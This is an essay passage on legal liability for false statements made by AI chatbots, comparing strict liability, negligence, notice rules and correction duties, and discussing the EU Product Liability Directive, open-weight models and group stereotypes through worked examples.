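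AEI defends the Georgia decision because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what they publish. The part of the decision about fault gives companies a reason to reduce errors, but the part about meaning gives them much less of one, because printing a warning costs almost nothing and improving a model costs a great deal. The duty on journalists also doesn't protect people when a false statement reaches the public directly. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's guide, draws this contrast between the Georgia case and the Minnesota solar company's case, in which Google's overview appeared next to cited sources that made it look reliable.

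A general notice helps a provider least after someone has reported a particular error. Walters never contacted OpenAI before he sued, but Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department before the statements in his lawsuit appeared. Quinn Emanuel warns AI companies that ignoring such a report is "a bad fact", though courts usually judge fault at the time of publication. That rule may not help a chatbot company much, because each reply to a new user comes after the report. If fifty customers had told the electricity supplier that its chatbot was wrong about the cancellation fee, the supplier would know the answer was false, but the next customer would not learn that from "AI can make mistakes".

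## How far a provider should have to answer

Once customers have reported the false answer about the cancellation fee, the electricity supplier plainly owes the next customer a correct one. It is less clear what a provider owes for a false statement that nobody has reported, or one that it took reasonable care to prevent. Commitment settles part of this, because whoever is committed to a claim has to defend it or take it back when challenged. Marsili's other duty, accountability, leaves open how much a provider should pay and to whom.

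### One false claim under four standards

Suppose a general chatbot falsely tells people who ask about Larkin Roofing, an imaginary firm, that a court once fined it for fraud. The chatbot gives this answer twenty times a week. After ten weeks the firm's owner finds out and complains, and the provider takes three weeks to make a correction that it could have made in one. By then 260 people have read the claim. If each reader costs the firm $100 in profit on average, the firm has lost $26,000.

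| Standard | What the provider pays | Loss left with the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for every false statement | $26,000 | $0 |
| Liability for carelessness | $26,000 if it built or tested the system carelessly; $4,000 if only its response to the complaint was careless; otherwise $0 | The rest |
| Liability after notice | $4,000, for the two weeks of delay | $22,000 |
| Duty only to correct | $0 | $26,000 |

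*Strict liability* is liability without any fault. It does not require a perfect system, but it makes the provider pay for the harm its system's errors cause. Suppose the chatbot's false accusations cost all the firms it describes $5 million a year, and an automatic check against court records would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of that. A provider under strict liability would buy the check. So would a provider liable only for carelessness, if courts would call it careless to go without. Neither would spend $4 million on a second check to prevent the last $2 million. If providers are liable only for carelessness, the firms bear that $2 million. Under strict liability the provider bears it, and so has a reason to look for cheaper checks that no court has thought of.

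A carelessness standard also requires the plaintiff to prove what a careful provider would have done. Mark Walters failed to prove this in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and a roofing firm would probably struggle to prove it too.

Liability after notice is easier to apply, but it relies on the people described to find errors in replies they may never see. A committed speaker owes at least a correction, however careful it was. But a duty only to correct gives a provider little reason to prevent errors, since it loses nothing by waiting for complaints. Correcting the system also doesn't help the 260 people who have already read the claim. A newspaper prints its correction for much the same readers who saw the mistake. A provider that stores conversations could likewise write to the people it misinformed, although it would have to search private chats to find them.

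### Reasonable care without a guilty mind

Much of the law depends on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to apply when a machine composed the words. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that companies could escape liability because their programs have no intentions. They propose two remedies that courts already use elsewhere. A court can presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ignore states of mind and ask whether the people behind the program acted reasonably. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, develop something closer to the first, a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They don't think this requires making the system a legal person.

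Ayres and Balkin prefer the test of reasonable conduct for false accusations. They compare the model to a badly designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist, whom the law expects to investigate before publishing. Designers would have to take reasonable care over the training text, filter and test the system, and keep updating it. They would also have to warn users where the risk of a damaging falsehood is high, but a warning wouldn't excuse a poor design. Users who publish a model's accusations would have to take reasonable steps to check them, at least until models are reliable enough to make checking unnecessary.

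Ayres and Balkin's proposal would change the law most for American public figures, who would no longer have to prove actual malice. They argue that this requirement protects people from being frightened into silence, and a program can't be frightened. But the company that runs the program can be, and it might respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss any politician's misconduct. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interest in receiving information doesn't justify a weaker standard, since the law doesn't excuse a malicious libel because people want to read it. But readers' main loss would be the true accusations that the company suppressed along with the false ones.

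Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, also want to drop the state-of-mind requirement, mainly because of its effect on engineering. An early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley himself had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The three argue that American law can reward a company for not knowing what its model gets wrong, since correcting the model may show that the company knew about the errors. Section 230 may likewise protect a system that quotes other people's horrific text word for word, but not one trained to write something better.

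Under their proposal, a company would be liable for a false statement only if it hadn't designed the system using standard practices for reducing that risk. Companies that followed agreed best practices would have a *safe harbor*, meaning protection from liability. One such practice might be for a search engine not to rely on generation alone when it claims to identify things on the web.

A safe harbor gives companies a clear reason to adopt known precautions, but no reason to go beyond them. If the company that accused Larkin Roofing had followed the whole list, Larkin would bear its entire loss, even if a cheap precaution missing from the list would have caught the mistake. The safe harbor's value therefore depends heavily on who writes the list and how often they revise it. If "standard practices" meant whatever most companies did, the standard would be low whenever most companies were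 careless.

### Holding companies to what a human employee would owe

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, written for the Guardian after the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company answers for the writers, lawyers and doctors it employs, so it should also answer for the software that does their jobs. Otherwise it could lower its legal risk by replacing people with software. Ayres and Balkin object to the same loophole.

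This is a strong argument for equal treatment, but equal treatment is less severe than Schneier and Sanders make it sound. A doctor commits malpractice only by falling below the expected standard of care, and an American newspaper doesn't have to pay for every inaccuracy. But a contract signed by an authorized employee binds the company no matter how careful everyone was. Under the same rules, the electricity supplier might have to honor free cancellation if its chatbot's answer amounted to an agreement, but Larkin Roofing would still have to prove carelessness.

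Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google's AI Overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. They multiply more than five trillion Google searches a year by an error rate of about 10%. This assumes every search produces an overview, so the real figure must be lower. They also say that most of the errors are harmless. The relevant number for liability is how many errors harm somebody, as an overview allegedly did when it called the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender. His lawsuit in Ontario was still pending in June 2026.

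Bhardwaj, in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, would make a provider's duty depend on how its system presents information. The provider would owe a duty of care if the system offers one authoritative answer, but would keep the protection of ordinary search if it only points to sources. Larkin Roofing could rely on this distinction because the chatbot gave users an answer rather than a list of pages to compare.

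### A legal duty to tell the truth

Most false sentences don't name anyone who could sue. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) focus mainly on these in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They use the term *careless speech* for plausible, confident text that contains small errors, oversimplifications, misleading references or bias. Each instance may do almost no harm, but they expect the cumulative effect to damage science, education and public debate over time.

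"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" reviews European law and finds duties to tell the truth for particular professions and institutions, such as scientific researchers and archives, but no general one. It proposes a duty on providers to minimize careless speech. The duty wouldn't require every answer to be true, but providers would have to draw on varied and representative sources, involve the public in decisions about contested subjects, and report to public institutions on how they did so.

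Such a duty suits the slightly slanted history summaries that moved readers' opinions in the experiment described earlier, since no reader could point to a loss. It helps Larkin Roofing less, because a general duty to improve a model compensates nobody, and a variety of viewpoints doesn't help establish whether a court fined the firm, which is a matter of court record. The German autocomplete ruling, which Wachter and colleagues treat as the most promising legal model, would help the firm more. They take the ruling's duty to act after notice to mean that a language model should be adjusted to correct known errors.

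Enforcing the broader duty would be difficult. Wachter and colleagues insist that no single body, public or private, should decide what is true, so a regulator would have to judge a provider's methods instead of its answers. But a provider could hold every required consultation and still produce an unreliable model.

### Errors, refusals and small companies

The usual objection to strong liability is that no known method removes all errors. Henderson and colleagues accept this and fear that strict liability would "threaten to shut down an entire new industry". The fact that some errors are unavoidable is a good reason not to punish every mistake as wrongdoing, but a weaker reason not to make providers pay for the damage. Airlines compensate passengers for lost suitcases even though they can't avoid losing some.

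Refusal is a more serious problem, because providers don't receive most of the value of their answers. Suppose a provider earns one cent each time someone asks whether a firm has been in legal trouble. One answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation that costs a firm $500. Under strict liability, the provider can expect to pay

$500 ÷ 10,000 = 5 cents per answer.

The provider loses four cents on each answer, so unless it can charge more, it will stop answering. If each answer is worth a dollar to the person who asks, the public then loses a dollar of benefit for every five cents of harm it avoids. Schneier and Sanders say they are "OK" with some uses of AI becoming unprofitable. They are right about services that do more harm than good, but this one does far more good. If providers were liable only for carelessness, a careful one would owe nothing and could keep answering, but the occasional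 firm that loses $500 through nobody's fault would have to bear the loss itself.

Henderson and colleagues predict that badly designed liability could produce systems that say only good things about people, or nothing at all. Such systems might hide true information about a sexual predator. Aesthetify's chatbot is a small example. A filter removes the word for a specialist doctor from its replies, which prevents the false claim that the two doctors are specialists but may also keep the chatbot from telling a patient plainly that they aren't.

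Under a notice rule, a provider will also tend to delete true statements if ignoring a complaint is expensive and deleting an answer is free. Henderson and colleagues point out that people have abused copyright complaints, and even invented lawsuits and judgments, to get truthful pages removed. A provider could reasonably ask Larkin Roofing for some evidence before acting, but the firm can't easily prove that no court anywhere has fined it. It should be enough for the provider to find that it has no source for the claim. A false claim is also hard to block in generated text, because the model composes each reply anew and a filter that catches one wording may miss the next.

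Liability is also harder on small companies. A $1 million judgment would hardly affect Google but could close a start-up. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), an article by two practicing lawyers, notes that business customers demand *indemnities*, promises that the AI company will cover their costs if someone sues for defamation. Large developers can afford to offer these, so liability could push customers towards the biggest companies. Exempting small providers would be a poor solution, because a false accusation does a roofing firm the same damage whichever company's chatbot made it. Affordable insurance would better protect both small providers and the people their chatbots defame, if insurers are willing to offer it.

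### What the new Product Liability Directive leaves out

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, applies a form of no-fault liability to software, which it counts as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the company disproves it. Contract terms can't exclude this liability, but warnings may still matter because the court considers how the company presented the product.

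None of this would help Larkin Roofing, even if it were a European company, because only human beings can claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), pure financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves trigger liability under the directive, though people may still sue under other laws. The electricity supplier's customer therefore couldn't recover the fee under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that companies sell under their own brand. The seller is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

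Suppose instead that a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and she falls ill. The directive covers this kind of damage, but its recitals state that information isn't a product and that the rules don't apply to the content of files such as e-books. The company could argue that its chatbot's advice is information, like a bad chapter in a medical book. She could answer that a book's text is finished before anyone opens it, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dangerous sentence while running, and that the recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Her argument seems better, but courts will have to settle the point.

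Member states have to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and several have been slow. An update to LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) lists only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws by August 2026. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that the German parliament first debated its bill in March. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government hadn't yet sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app he built with AI, argues that the directive matters more than the EU's AI Act to small businesses that make their own software.

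A separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled some of the gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded its return, while a leading center-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. Reviving the old text would do little about false statements. As Wachter and colleagues explained, it would have helped claimants mainly by creating a presumption that applied when a company had broken a duty such as those in the AI Act, and that Act doesn't require general language models to be accurate.

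### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

The developer and the deployer can prevent different mistakes. The electricity supplier can check answers about its own fees, but only the developer can retrain the model. Wachter and colleagues note that a platform using someone else's model often can't adjust it. Ayres and Balkin would therefore give different duties to the company that trains a base model, the company that adapts it, and the company that offers it to users.

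That division makes sense between companies, but the customer shouldn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. The supplier invited her question and put its name on the answer. If the model invented a fee despite having the correct price list, the supplier can still compensate her and then seek the money from the developer. The companies can agree to this in advance by including indemnities in their contract, although a small deployer may have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

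The European Union's product liability directive takes a similar approach to physical harm. A company that puts its name or trademark on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if another company made it. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and the injured person may claim the full amount from either. Suppose a pharmacy chain sells a health app under its own name, using a developer's model, and the app gives the dangerous advice about alcohol. If the cause was an outdated leaflet the pharmacy loaded into the app, the developer has a defense, because the fault lay in the design of the finished product. If the model contradicted a correct leaflet, both companies may have to pay. The same approach would suit false statements that cost people money, but the directive doesn't cover them.

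### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can run a copy without the developer's knowledge. If such a copy accuses Larkin Roofing of fraud and the company complains, the developer can correct the next version but not the copies on other people's computers. Liability after notice and a duty to correct therefore work only against whoever runs a copy as a service. If nobody does, the only remaining question is how much care the developer took before release.

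A developer that publishes parameters for others to build on also isn't inviting anyone to ask it about roofing firms, and it is hard to see how it could be committed to every sentence that strangers' copies of its model produce. Like the ladder maker, it can still owe people a safe design. A man who runs the model at home and posts its accusation against a roofing firm online has made the claim himself, and under Ayres and Balkin's proposal he should have checked it first. If he only reads the accusation and hires another roofer, the firm loses a job and will probably never find out why.

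The European Union exempts free and open-source software from the directive if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A free release can still be commercial, and a court might well find that it is if a company publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services. Some downloadable models have licenses that restrict their use, and these models may not count as open source. Someone who substantially changes a model, perhaps by removing its safeguards, and then offers the result commercially is liable for it as a manufacturer.

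### Stereotypes that nobody can sue over

A provider can be committed to a false statement without being legally liable for it, most clearly when the statement is about a group. When Google displayed "Kannada" as the ugliest language in India, it was publicly committed to a claim that insulted tens of millions of people. But a person who sues for defamation generally has to show that the statement was about her, and a claim about such a large group isn't about any particular member. If Google had written that one Kannada teacher spoke an ugly dialect because she was uneducated, she would have had a better case, even though the claim would have insulted far fewer people.

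Discrimination law doesn't fill this gap, because it mostly concerns how employers, landlords and businesses treat people. An employer that uses a language model to rank applicants, and so rejects speakers of African American English, may be breaking the law even if the model never states a stereotype. A user who reads the stereotype in a chatbot's answer usually has no claim, since nobody has refused her anything. A statement alone can occasionally count as discrimination. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated by publicly announcing that it wouldn't hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. But that announcement was about the employer's own jobs and was likely to deter people from applying. A chatbot's generalization about immigrants wouldn't deter applicants in the same way.

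The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it doesn't depend on an individual victim. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to deal with certain risks to society, including harm to human rights. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2024 that the act probably wouldn't cover a company offering only a chatbot, because it was written for services that carry or store other people's content. They argued that it would still cover a search engine or social network that builds in a language model. If they are right, regulators could ask about the same stereotype when it appears in Google's search results but not when a separate chatbot produces it. Even when a search engine is covered, the people insulted get no compensation under the act.

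Covert patterns in generated stories are even harder to address through liability. No single story commits the provider to the stereotype, and no reader can sue over how often the bankers in these stories are Jewish. Le Jeune and colleagues found such patterns by testing systems from outside, and a provider could do the same with its own. A duty to run such tests and publish the results would suit this harm better than damages, because it does not depend on a false statement or an identifiable victim.
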